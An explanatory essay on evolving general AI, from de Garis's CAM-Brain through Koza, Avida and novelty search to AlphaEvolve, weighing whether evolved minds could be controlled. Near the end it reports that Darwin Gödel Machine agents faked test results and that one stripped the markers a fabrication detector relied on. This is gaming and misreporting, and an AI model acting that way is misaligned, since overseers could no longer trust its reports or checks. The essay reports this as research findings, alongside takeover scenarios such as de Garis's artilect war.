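# Artificial evolution as a route to general AI, and whether evolved minds could be controlled

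## Hugo de Garis: minds can be evolved but not controlled

Artificial evolution is a way of making programs, circuits and neural networks (networks of simulated brain cells) without designing them. A computer generates many random candidates, scores them, copies the best with small random changes and repeats the process. Engineers mostly use it for narrow tasks, but from the 1990s on, some researchers proposed it as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities about as broad as a human's. They argued that nobody knew how to design a mind, but evolution had already produced one.

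Critics of the proposal have doubted both that evolution would work and that anyone could control what it produced. These doubts are independent. Whether evolution works depends on how much computation the search takes and on whether scores keep rising until the candidates reach general intelligence. Control depends on what the winning candidates pursue, and on whether they keep pursuing it outside the test used to select them. Dog breeders know almost nothing about canine neurons and mostly get obedient dogs, so ignorance of the mechanism does not by itself rule out control. Similarly, someone who thinks evolution is hopelessly slow still has no reason to trust what a much faster computer might one day evolve.

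Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who worked in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China, believed that artificial evolution would produce minds and that attempts to control them would fail. He spent most of two decades trying to evolve artificial brains while warning that their successors might exterminate humanity.

### The genetic algorithm

De Garis's tool was the genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that writes each candidate as a string of bits, called a chromosome by analogy with biology. In a popular article, de Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, describe a loop that runs roughly as follows:

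1. Fill a population with random strings, each of which codes for a possible solution.
2. Decode every string, try the solution out on the problem and give it a number, its fitness. The rule that produces the number is the fitness function.
3. Delete the low scorers and copy the high scorers.
4. Change a few bits of the copies at random (mutation). Some versions also splice together the strings of two parents.
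5. Go back to step 2, and continue for hundreds of generations.

Most mutations make a candidate worse. Occasionally one makes it better, and its descendants then crowd out the rest.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts a single network by calculating how each connection should change to reduce the error. A genetic algorithm needs only an overall score for each candidate, so it can work where that calculation is impossible, but it gets much less information from each trial.

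De Garis was drawn to artificial evolution by what he called its "complexity independence". In *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis (1996) argued that the internal complexity of an evolving system is irrelevant as long as its fitness scores keep rising, so engineers can build things too complex for them to design. He admitted that the resulting systems tend to be black boxes. The weak point in his argument is that nothing in the algorithm guarantees that scores will keep rising, and engineers can find out how far they will rise for a given kind of circuit only by trying.

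### The CAM-Brain Machine

In 1993, de Garis began trying to build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001 at ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto. In December 1997 the writer Damien Broderick posted a passage from de Garis's website to the Extropians list, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology, as *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains* (Broderick 1997). In it, de Garis still expected to reach a billion neurons on time. A year later his team had cut the figure to 40 million at most.

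The centrepiece was evolvable hardware, meaning reprogrammable chips whose circuits are set by an evolutionary algorithm. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) explains the design in detail. The machine evolves one small network, or module, at a time. A module is a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, 13,824 in all, with room for 1,152 neurons. Each cell starts blank except for six bits of the chromosome. The machine makes some of the cells into neurons, which send growth signals to their neighbours. A blank cell that receives a signal becomes a piece of axon (outgoing wire) or dendrite (incoming wire), and its six bits determine whether the signal goes straight on, turns, splits or stops. When growth ends, branching wires fill the cube and connect the neurons.

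The machine then tests each module by feeding pulses into chosen points on the surface of the cube. Each neuron adds up the pulses that reach it, counting some inputs as negative, and fires when the sum passes a threshold. The machine compares the pulses that come out with a target pattern, and the closeness of the match is the module's fitness. The best chromosomes, each about 91,000 bits long, breed the next generation. A long run might grow and test 60,000 modules, which took up to 69 minutes on the team's earlier computer and would take about one second on the new machine, according to the report. But the report also gives 829 billion cell updates for such a run and a top speed of 152 billion a second, which works out at about five and a half seconds, still far faster than the earlier computer.

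Evolution was to stop once the finished modules, up to 32,768 of them, were placed in a large memory. Human "evolutionary engineers" would decide what each module should do and write its fitness function, and human "brain architects" would draw the connections between modules with ordinary circuit-design software. De Garis and colleagues estimated that each module would take half an hour of thought, so four engineers could specify a full brain in two years. They said the architecture was probably their biggest challenge. The brain was to control a life-sized robot kitten with 23 motors, which they chose partly because it would attract the press, and they hoped the publicity would bring more funding.

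So "evolving a brain" overstates evolution's role in the plan, which was for people to organise evolved parts into a brain.

### What the modules could do

The team began with exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If a module could not evolve to do that, they wrote, the whole approach would be in doubt. They gave the module the four possible pairs of inputs, held each pair steady for 64 clock ticks and awarded a point for every tick with the right output, for a maximum of 256. With a population of 15, the best module after about 20 generations scored 63, 57, 56 and 64 on the four cases, or 240 in total. Nearly all of the 16 missing points were lost because signals take time to cross the cube, which left the output at 0 for the first seven or eight ticks of the two cases where it should have been 1. The remaining error was one stray pulse. XOR is a trivial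 circuit for a human engineer, but the test checked whether the growth rules could produce logic at all.

The team also evolved modules for harder targets. One had to output 30 zeros, then 20 ones, then 20 zeros. It reached a perfect score after about 150 generations, or about 50 once the team had packed in more neurons. They were surprised that evolution worked so quickly with such a long chromosome, and guessed that there are so many adequate solutions that the search soon finds one. When de Garis and Korkin tried to evolve a module that traced an arbitrary curve, its output followed the curve fairly well for a while and then drifted away. They concluded that longer behaviours would need several modules working in turn.

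The team thought its most significant result was a detector of moving lines, modelled on cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual system of the cat. The module had a 12 × 12 grid of inputs. In one test, the rows of the grid fired one after another, like a bar of light moving down a retina. In the other, 12 randomly placed inputs fired at each tick. Fitness depended on the difference in output between the two tests. The best module produced 35 more pulses over 90 ticks for the moving line than for the random inputs. De Garis and his colleagues had "no idea" how it did so, and summed up their method as "superior engineering, but inferior science". They expected hardly anyone to care how a particular module worked once there were millions.

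The name "line-motion detector" goes beyond what the scores support. The fitness function rewarded modules for distinguishing a line moving in one direction from random noise. It did not include a stationary line or a line moving the other way, so a module that responded the same way to all three kinds of line could have scored just as well. Without understanding the circuit, researchers could determine what it detects only through further tests.

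The team got all of these results from software simulations run before the machine existed. The conference papers *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (De Garis, Buller and colleagues, 2001) and *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis, De Penning and colleagues, 2001) then reported experiments on the hardware itself. Their abstracts confirm the speed, with 100 generations of 100 modules taking a few seconds. They give no scores for quality and state only that single modules must evolve adequately before anyone can build a brain from them.

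### The missing architecture

Subscribers to the Extropians mailing list had already criticised the plan. On 26 January 2000, in a thread about de Garis's "fake neurons", Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young AI theorist and later one of the best-known writers on AI risk, pointed out that the human brain has hundreds of regions with different local wiring, an intricate system of communication between them, and learning processes that draw in further structure from the senses. Unless de Garis had a plan for giving his network equal richness, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote, he would end up with "a big honkin' earthworm". Leitl (2000), replying in the same thread, defended genetic algorithms against the charge that they are merely random, but did not see the point of assembling the blocks by hand. He considered size necessary but not sufficient, and called the simulated neurons "Potyemkin's villages".

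De Garis more or less conceded the point about architecture. In a letter that reached the list on 7 February, de Garis (2000) said that his biggest challenge was joining 64,000 modules (the planned number had doubled), and that he had no experience yet of putting many together. He insisted that brain building would not be random, because human architects would provide the overall design.

I think Yudkowsky's objection is right about this machine, but it is not an objection to evolving minds.

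Natural evolution produced the brain's regions and wiring as well as its neurons. De Garis had left the regions and wiring to people, so his project could not show whether artificial evolution can produce them. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel from about the same time, identifies a deeper limitation. Someone has to specify exactly which outputs a module should give for which inputs, and much of what a mind learns, such as how to deal with other minds, does not come in that form.

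### Two unfinished brains

De Garis moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, in February 2000. His account of what followed, which Broderick (2002) reposted to the list that August as *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, is one side of a quarrel. Starlab bought a machine for half a million dollars. At first, switching it on often cut the power to the building, and it worked properly only after a move to larger premises. By then the head of the laboratory still had not paid the full price, and the colleague who had designed the hardware turned it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in the middle of 2001. De Garis, who had seen the machine run for about a month, called it breathtaking and supposed that the other machines were sitting unused.

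In the same message, de Garis announced a change of mind. De Garis wrote that a classical computer can only sample the 2^N possible chromosomes of N bits, and that an evolutionary algorithm is a way of sampling them. A quantum computer could score all of them at once, which would make evolution redundant. This is too optimistic, because although a quantum computer can process all the strings in superposition, a measurement returns only one of them. For an unstructured search, the best possible speedup reduces about 2^N steps to about 2^(N/2), which is still far too many for chromosomes of 91,000 bits.

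De Garis soon went back to evolution with the China-Brain Project, which he led at Xiamen University from 2008. As before, human architects would assemble evolved modules to control a robot, this time a two-legged model called NAO. After six months, de Garis, Zhou and colleagues reported in *The China-Brain Project* that they had a budget of 10.5 million yuan, a staff of about 20 and a target of 10,000 to 50,000 modules by the end of 2011. They had evolved a face detector using three photographs of one person as positive examples and six of two other people as negative ones. It also recognised the first person in photographs not used to evolve it. Their shoe detectors rejected faces about 95% of the time. They had given up on evolving the robot's movements and adopted the manufacturer's software instead. They had not yet built their first "micro-brain", which was to have about a dozen modules.

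In *Will China Build AGI First?* (July 2009), Goertzel described showing the laboratory's robot to university officials while discussing funding with them. De Garis retired in late 2010. *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011) still presents the brain as yet to be built, and there seems to be no published account of a finished one.

Money problems and quarrels stopped the first project, so its end is little evidence about whether minds can evolve. But neither project got far enough to provide evidence that they can. De Garis did demonstrate that small networks evolve quickly to fit a target that someone has specified.

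### The artilect war

De Garis did not think his kitten was dangerous, and he told Goertzel that real AI was many decades away. He feared "artilects", his word for machines far more intelligent than humans. He explained these fears at length in a 2005 book, *The Artilect War*, and more briefly in a 2008 conference paper with the same title. In the paper, he estimates the capacity of the human brain at 10^16 bit operations a second (10^11 neurons, 10^4 connections each, 10 signals a second) and that of a hand-held device storing one bit per atom at 10^40. He wrongly expected such storage by about 2020, but his argument does not depend on the date.

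De Garis predicts that people will divide over whether to build artilects. "Cosmists" will want to build them, out of something like religious awe and a belief that humanity's destiny is to create a higher form of being. "Terrans" will oppose them because artilects might come to regard humans as pests. "Cyborgs" will hope to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans will count them as enemies too.

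In de Garis's scenario, humans could not defeat artilects once they existed, so the Terrans must act before any are built. They would rather kill some millions of Cosmists than risk the whole species. The Cosmists can foresee this and will arm themselves in advance. When the Terrans seize the world government that de Garis expects by mid-century and begin a purge, the Cosmists strike back, and the war, fought with late 21st-century weapons, kills billions.

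The first-strike logic holds only if killing the Cosmists is the only way to stop them. A world government strong enough to be worth seizing might be able to enforce a ban, and the paper does not explain why it would fail to. The evidence for two camps ready to fight is also poor. De Garis used to ask his lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and they split between 60/40 and 40/60. He took the even split as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. Yet he also remarked that most people, himself included, were highly ambivalent, so it is not obvious that they would fight a war of extermination over the question.

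De Garis gets his forecast of billions of deaths by extrapolating from the Napoleonic wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars, picked for their size, are a weak basis for a trend. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 million people by 1864, does not fit it, and neither do the six decades after 1945, when no war killed nearly as many people as either world war. Even a sound trend would predict only how deadly a major war would be, not that artilects would cause one. Yudkowsky complained in June 2000 that forecasts like these seemed chosen for dramatic impact over realism. Goertzel, who admired de Garis, expected any new world war to be about religion, money and national pride.

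Evolution plays a surprisingly small part in the war scenario. The paper asserts that artilects will be too complex to build except by evolution, and uses this in one of its six Terran arguments, "unpredictable complexity". According to that argument, evolved artilects are potentially threatening because nobody can predict how they will behave. The war scenario doesn't depend on this, because a designed artilect might also regard humans as pests.

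De Garis made a fuller argument about control in *The 21st Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), which he wrote in 1989, before he had built anything. He imagines a machine that experiments on itself, making random changes to its own structure and keeping those that succeed. The structures at the top of its design supply the standards for judging these changes. No higher structure supplies a standard for judging changes to the top ones, so if the machine alters those, the only test left may be survival, as in biology. Humans could not foresee the effects of such changes, because that would take a greater intellect than theirs. The changes might remove the "moral circuits" that once gave the machine some sympathy for people, so de Garis thought it naive to rely on built-in rules like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots.

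De Garis's argument concerns what a machine does to itself after its makers have finished, whatever method they used. It is therefore separate from the later dispute on the Extropians list over whether anyone could control an evolved AI. A machine that randomly changed the structures holding its goals would be just as hard to control if humans had designed every part of it. The argument would also not apply to an evolved machine that its makers prevented from changing after the last generation. De Garis gives no reason why a machine clever enough to redesign itself would make random changes to those structures. Part of his conclusion also comes from his definition, since he accepts that people will build intelligent machines that stay obedient but does not count them as artilects.

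## The case that evolution can produce general intelligence

De Garis evolved small parts and left the rest of the brain to human architects. Other researchers gave evolution a larger role, and some had stronger results.

### Koza and the invention machine

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and improving it by trial. The machine's structure would be its hereditary material, changes to that structure would be mutations, and the experimenter's judgement would replace natural selection. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, quotes the passage in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010) as a forerunner of genetic programming, which applies evolution to computer programs or circuit designs. He had argued in a 1992 book that virtually every problem in artificial intelligence can be restated as a search for a program, and that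 genetic programming can carry out the search. If he was right, genetic programming could be used to search for a program with general intelligence.

Genetic programming stores each program as a tree. The formula (x + 2) × y has the multiplication at its root, with one branch for x + 2 and another for y. To breed it with (x − y) + 7, the computer picks a branch at random in each parent and swaps them. If it picks x + 2 and x − y, the children are (x − y) × y and (x + 2) + 7. A program can still run after one whole branch replaces another, whereas swapping random stretches of program text would usually produce nonsense.

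To evolve circuits, Koza's group bred trees of building instructions. Each tree started from a simple "embryo", often a single wire, and added components and connections to it. The goal of one run was a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones. The best circuit in the first, random generation had a single working part, a capacitor leading from the signal path to ground. Fast signals pass through a capacitor more easily than slow ones, so this circuit drained away a little of what it was supposed to block. Selection could build on this small advantage. The best circuit at the end of the run was a ladder of seven rungs. Each rung had a capacitor to ground and, in line with the signal, an inductor, which holds back fast signals. George Campbell had patented this design in 1917, and Koza judged that the evolved circuit infringed the patent.

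Nobody had told the program about ladders. Koza's group supplied a list of components, ways of connecting them, a simulator and a score.

Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it met any one of eight criteria:

- it matched or improved on a patented invention, or was itself patentable;
- it equalled a result that a peer-reviewed journal had once accepted as new;
- it equalled a result in an archive kept by recognised experts;
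- it deserved publication regardless of how it was made;
- it equalled or beat the latest human solution to a long-standing problem;
- it equalled something its field had considered an achievement when it was first discovered;
- it solved a problem of indisputable difficulty;
- it held its own in a regulated contest against people or human-written programs.

An earlier abstract, *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*, counted 36 such results and called the method "an automated invention machine". By 2010 Koza counted at least 76, of which 31 involved patents. Two of those were new inventions that earned a patent for better ways of controlling machinery.

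The standard is lower than its name suggests, because a search that arrived at Campbell's filter in 1996 matched an engineer of 1917. The list also includes a football-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones. Still, most of the evolved designs were not copies. Across two sets of six patented circuits and lenses, evolved designs matched the function of all twelve but infringed only two of the patents.

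Koza expected faster computers to bring a growing flow of more impressive results. Between 1987 and 2002 his group used five computer systems, the last about 13,900 times as fast as the first. The first produced only toy solutions, while the last produced 12 human-competitive results, and the two new inventions came from a run of almost 29 days on that last system. But the group also improved its methods over those 15 years, so his figures don't show how much of the progress came from faster hardware.

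General intelligence is a harder target, and the difficulty has little to do with speed. Each of Koza's runs began from random trees and ended with an answer to one problem. He recommended the method for problems with a clear objective and a good simulator, and nobody has a simulator that can score a candidate mind the way a circuit simulator scores a filter.

Koza left steering to the user, who writes the fitness measure. He granted that the measure generally omits some of what a human inventor would have had in mind. He also thought engineers would trust the results more because they came out in the notation engineers already use, which is a fair point for something as small as a filter with 14 parts.

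### Digital organisms

Researchers in artificial life let programs evolve without a set target. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), by the ecologist Thomas Ray, describes Tierra, a simulated computer that Ray seeded with a single program 80 instructions long. The program only copied itself, and did so imperfectly. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time, and a "reaper" deleted the oldest and most faulty of them. Ray wrote no fitness function, but programs that left more copies became more common.

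Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying themselves and ran their neighbours' code instead. Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. Ray had not programmed any of these behaviours, and he did not expect to direct such evolution. In a later proposal for a "reserve" of digital organisms spread across many networked computers, he imagined people capturing useful programs and domesticating them, as farmers once did with wild plants and animals.

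Avida, a successor to Tierra, let researchers test how complex abilities arise. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues began each population with 3,600 identical 50-instruction programs that could only copy themselves. A program that performed one of nine logic functions on its inputs received extra energy, and so ran and reproduced faster. The simplest functions doubled its energy, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree, which is the opposite of XOR, the function de Garis's team tested first. Avida's only built-in logic operation is NAND ("not both"), and a program must coordinate at least five NANDs to perform EQU.

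When the researchers rewarded all nine functions, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It evolved in none of another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward, even though these went through more variants on average (about 21 million against 12 million). No particular simpler function was essential. When the researchers left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, in 36 combinations, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations and at least once under every combination.

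The team could also trace every ancestor of a winning program. In one population, a single mutation produced EQU at the 111th mutational step. EQU depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, 22 of which were also used for simpler functions. The mutation just before it had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Yet when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. A search that always discarded the worse of two candidates would have missed this route.

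Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and replied that this is what evolutionary theory requires. The reply is a good one in biology, but it leaves a problem for anyone hoping to evolve a mind. Somebody, or something in the environment, has to reward the simpler abilities from which intelligence can be built, and nobody has a list of them. Lenski and colleagues did not offer one. They were studying how complex features evolve and made no claim about building or steering minds.

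Evolution in worlds like these has also tended to stall. A program in Avida can earn each reward only once in its life, and the list of rewards is fixed. The winning lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced could perform all nine functions by step 306 of 344, after which it could gain only by copying itself more efficiently. In Tierra, success depended only on copying, and shorter programs generally copied themselves faster, so selection often favoured simplicity. On Earth, by contrast, new species keep creating new ways for others to survive. Trees gave animals somewhere to climb, and the climbing animals became prey for predators. Tierra's parasites did something similar for a while, but there was little else in their world to exploit.

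Artificial-life researchers call the missing property open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms without a fixed target. Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard tried to measure it in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998). They found that adaptive novelty kept growing in the fossil record, but not in the artificial worlds they examined. Researchers still disagree about whether the solution is a larger world, a richer one or a better way of encoding the organisms.

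### Goertzel's mixed design

Goertzel, who worked with de Garis in China, doubted that the remedy was worth waiting for. In November 2010, commenting on a plan to evolve simulated animals until the right arrangement of brain areas appeared, he called it "very naive" to expect a good mental architecture to emerge from such simple experiments. In his own open-source AGI project, OpenCog, people designed the architecture and used evolution for one task within it.

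In a doctoral thesis, Moshe Looks (2006) set out MOSES ("meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search") to address a weakness of ordinary genetic programming. Many random changes are wasted because two programs can look different but behave identically, and changing one symbol can break a program that works. MOSES takes one fairly good program, the exemplar, and rewrites it in a standard form without redundant parts. It then marks the places where the program could usefully vary and searches for better variations at those places. The best of the resulting programs go back into the pool, where any of them may become the next exemplar.

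In *Probabilistic Evolutionary Learning Overview*, Goertzel, Looks and colleagues gave evolution a central role in their theory of how the mind works, as the process that keeps making new concepts and procedures from fragments of old ones. But OpenCog also had a separate engine for probabilistic reasoning, and Goertzel thought that every method had strengths and weaknesses. For example, it would be wasteful to evolve the answer that a robin has lungs if the system already knows that a robin is a bird and that all birds have lungs, because it can infer the answer in one step.

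OpenCog did not get far enough to test the design. Goertzel estimated that his team had built perhaps 40% of it by October 2010 and perhaps half by early 2012, and he warned that 40% of a brain does not have 40% of a brain's abilities. The team intended to build a "toddler" that people would then have to educate.

Goertzel said far more about control than Koza or Ray did. He was answering the Singularity Institute, a research group co-founded by Yudkowsky. Some of its supporters had told him that success in building AGI would kill everyone. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) described the institute as believing that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity but rejected "very probably", for which he had seen no careful argument. He doubted that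 human values are so fragile that a near miss would be catastrophic. He also expected progress towards human-level AI to be gradual enough for people to study early systems before any system could improve itself explosively.

He did not think safety could be proved anyway. A proof would hold only under assumptions about physics that might be wrong, and it would need a mathematical definition of "safe", which nobody has. He also suspected that any mind running on a realistic amount of hardware must be somewhat unpredictable. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) therefore suggested ways to improve the odds of friendliness, including a stable hierarchy of goals, long ethical instruction suited to the system's stage of development, and close human involvement while the system first learned to improve itself.

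The disagreement sharpened when Goertzel debated Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). The institute often argued that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to pick one at random. He intended to give his system friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care.

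*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that intelligent agents with very different final goals would probably pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost anything. Goertzel objected that this would follow only if the agents were produced by something like natural selection rather than careful engineering. Muehlhauser replied that selection was irrelevant, because any system that plans well will recognize that such intermediate goals are useful.

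Goertzel's objection is odd coming from an advocate of evolution. If it is right, Bostrom's argument does not apply to a carefully engineered mind but may still apply to an evolved one. The objection therefore defends OpenCog only to the extent that people, rather than selection, determine what the system wants. Goertzel's intuition was that a well-raised OpenCog would be benevolent, but he could rationally defend only the claim that it "might turn out benevolent if raised properly".

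### Searching for novelty

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that if nobody knows which intermediate steps lead to intelligence, a search that rewards only progress towards it will throw most of them away. In their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they point out that computers depended on vacuum tubes, which nobody had invented with computers in mind.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative was novelty search, which they tested most fully in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They used neuroevolution, in which evolution sets the structure or connection strengths of a neural network, to find a controller for a simulated robot in a maze. An ordinary fitness function scored each robot by how close it came to the exit. In a maze with a dead end near the exit, robots that entered the dead end scored well, so evolution got stuck there and only 3 of 40 runs succeeded. Novelty search ignored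 the exit and scored each robot by how far it finished from the nearest final positions of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. Robots that stopped at the same wall as others scored badly, so the population spread through the maze, and 39 of 40 runs found a robot that reached the exit.

Novelty search succeeded in the maze partly because the walls limited where robots could go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the empty space outside, robots could keep being novel indefinitely by wandering off in new directions, and novelty search did little better than the ordinary method. The experimenters had also chosen to measure novelty by where a robot ended up. Possible minds can differ in endless useless ways, and there is no obvious equivalent of a final position by which to compare them.

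Jeff Clune, who often worked with both of them, turned this line of research into a programme for building general intelligence. In *AI-GAs: AI-generating algorithms* (2019), he contrasted it with what he called the manual path, on which researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and then fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm would discover these components itself. It would need three pillars: a search for better network architectures, a search for better learning algorithms, and the automatic generation of environments to learn in. His main evidence that such an algorithm can exist was that evolution on Earth was one. He conceded that evolution had used an enormous amount of computation, but thought researchers could find shortcuts. He was also happy to use gradient descent instead of evolution at any level where it worked better.

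Environments were the pillar with the least previous work behind them. POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley published in 2019, gives an idea of what Clune had in mind. It evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and regularly tried walkers from one course on another. Some walkers mastered courses that the same training method could not solve when it started on them directly. So POET found the kind of intermediate steps that Avida's experimenters had to supply by hand. But its programmers had written only gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground, so it could never have evolved a course that required language.

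Three members of this group, Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, argued in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) that control and creativity conflict in open-ended search. People run such a search to produce things they did not foresee. Restricting it to outcomes they already understand reduces what they get from it, but giving it more freedom makes its results harder to predict. They presented this as an unsolved research problem.

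### Language models as mutators

Every method described so far uses much of its computation on candidates that random changes have broken. A language model trained on a large amount of human code can propose changes that a programmer might make. Lehman, Stanley and colleagues tried this in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), and the approach has since produced the most impressive results in program evolution.

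Alexander Novikov and colleagues described Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve in 2025. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function to score the results. Gemini models read earlier programs and their scores, then propose edits. The system runs and scores the edited programs and keeps a varied set of good ones as parents. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best method since 1969 had needed 49. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it sped up a step in Gemini's own training, which cut total training time by 1%. Results were worse when the team switched off the evolutionary part and had the models edit the original program each time, so selection contributed to AlphaEvolve's performance.

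Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues applied the same principle to the program that does the editing. Their *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) evolves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the software that gives it tools and tells it how to proceed. Each agent rewrites that software, the system tests the offspring on programming problems, and any that still work join an archive from which later parents come. The researchers deliberately kept weaker agents, since some of them had better descendants than the leaders did. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages.

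Evolution improved the tools and procedures around the agents' language model, such as the way an agent views and edits files, but left the model itself unchanged. Both AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine get most of their general ability from models that gradient descent has already trained on an immense amount of human writing. They are good evidence that evolution can extend an existing intelligence, but almost no evidence that it can produce one from nothing. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 successor by Zhang, Clune and others, lets the agents rewrite the previously fixed procedure by which they improve themselves, and extends the method beyond coding to work such as reviewing papers and grading mathematics. It still relies on trained language models, so it does not change this conclusion.

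The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed one of its own checks. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had not run, and even wrote fake results. The researchers set the system to evolve away from this, using a function that detected fabrication by looking for special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. The fabrication continued, but the function could no longer detect it. The researchers found out by reading their record of every change in the agent's ancestry.

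## How much computation it would take to evolve intelligence

In September 2000, subscribers to the Extropians mailing list argued about whether anyone could breed a friendly AI and how much computation that would take. J. R. Molloy, who favoured the idea, pointed out that living things take days or decades to produce a new generation, while a computer can do it in microseconds. Eugene Leitl asked whether Molloy had ever done a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Leitl thought the process would take far more than a few minutes unless evolution started well above the "urslime". Samantha Atkins objected that replaying evolution from bacteria to humans would certainly need a fast computer. Molloy answered that nobody had to replay all of it, because evolution could begin with digital agents that were already intelligent.

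Microseconds are plausible for very small programs. A good home computer in 2000 performed about a billion operations a second, or about a thousand per microsecond, which is enough to simulate one very simple neuron for one second. A candidate mind has to perceive, learn and act before anyone can score it, and that test takes vastly more computation than copying the candidate. Molloy's other suggestion, starting from intelligent agents, was better because it would avoid most of that computation, but no such agents existed in 2000.

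### The argument from evolution

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Nick Bostrom distinguished two evolutionary arguments for the feasibility of AI. Both start from the premise that evolution produced human intelligence, so the task cannot be extremely hard for evolution. The first argument adds that engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do by some method what a blind process did. The second adds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the evolutionary search itself, so only this argument depends on how much computation evolution used.

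The inference that both arguments share is weaker than it looks. Even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced intelligence, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because observers must exist to collect it. Shulman's lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compare intelligence with sonar. We would not expect to find sonar on Earth if it were absurdly hard to evolve, so bats are evidence that it isn't. Our existence is not the same kind of evidence, because nobody would be around to notice if intelligence had failed to evolve.

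Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Shulman and Bostrom explained the two main rules with a story in which God tosses a coin. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You know the setup, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some class. You start with even odds. A room number of ten or below was certain on heads and had a 1% chance on tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails.
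- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. You start out thinking tails 100 times as likely, because it creates 100 times as many people, and the room number brings you back to even odds.

If we apply the self-sampling assumption to all evolved civilisations, our existence is not evidence about how hard it is to evolve intelligence, because every such civilisation will find that it evolved, however hard that was. Under the self-indication assumption, easy evolution is far more probable, since it produces many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that someone who accepts this assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if the biological evidence favoured the opposite conclusion by a trillion trillion to one. The self-indication assumption also makes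 it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided the prior probability of that was above zero. I find it hard to accept a rule that makes the biological evidence almost irrelevant to a question about biology, but the self-sampling assumption also has a weakness, because someone has to choose which class of observers to apply it to.

### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Under the self-sampling assumption, biology can still help us estimate how hard it is to evolve intelligence, because the selection effect guarantees only that observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry.

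The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. It therefore seems fairly easy for evolution to turn something like a worm into a clever animal.

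Luck could still have played a part before the worm or after the crow. The worm already had neurons, and its nervous system may have had some rare quality that made it easy to extend. The step from crow to human may also be very hard. No other living species has reached human intelligence, but this is weak evidence because the first species to develop technology may prevent a second from evolving.

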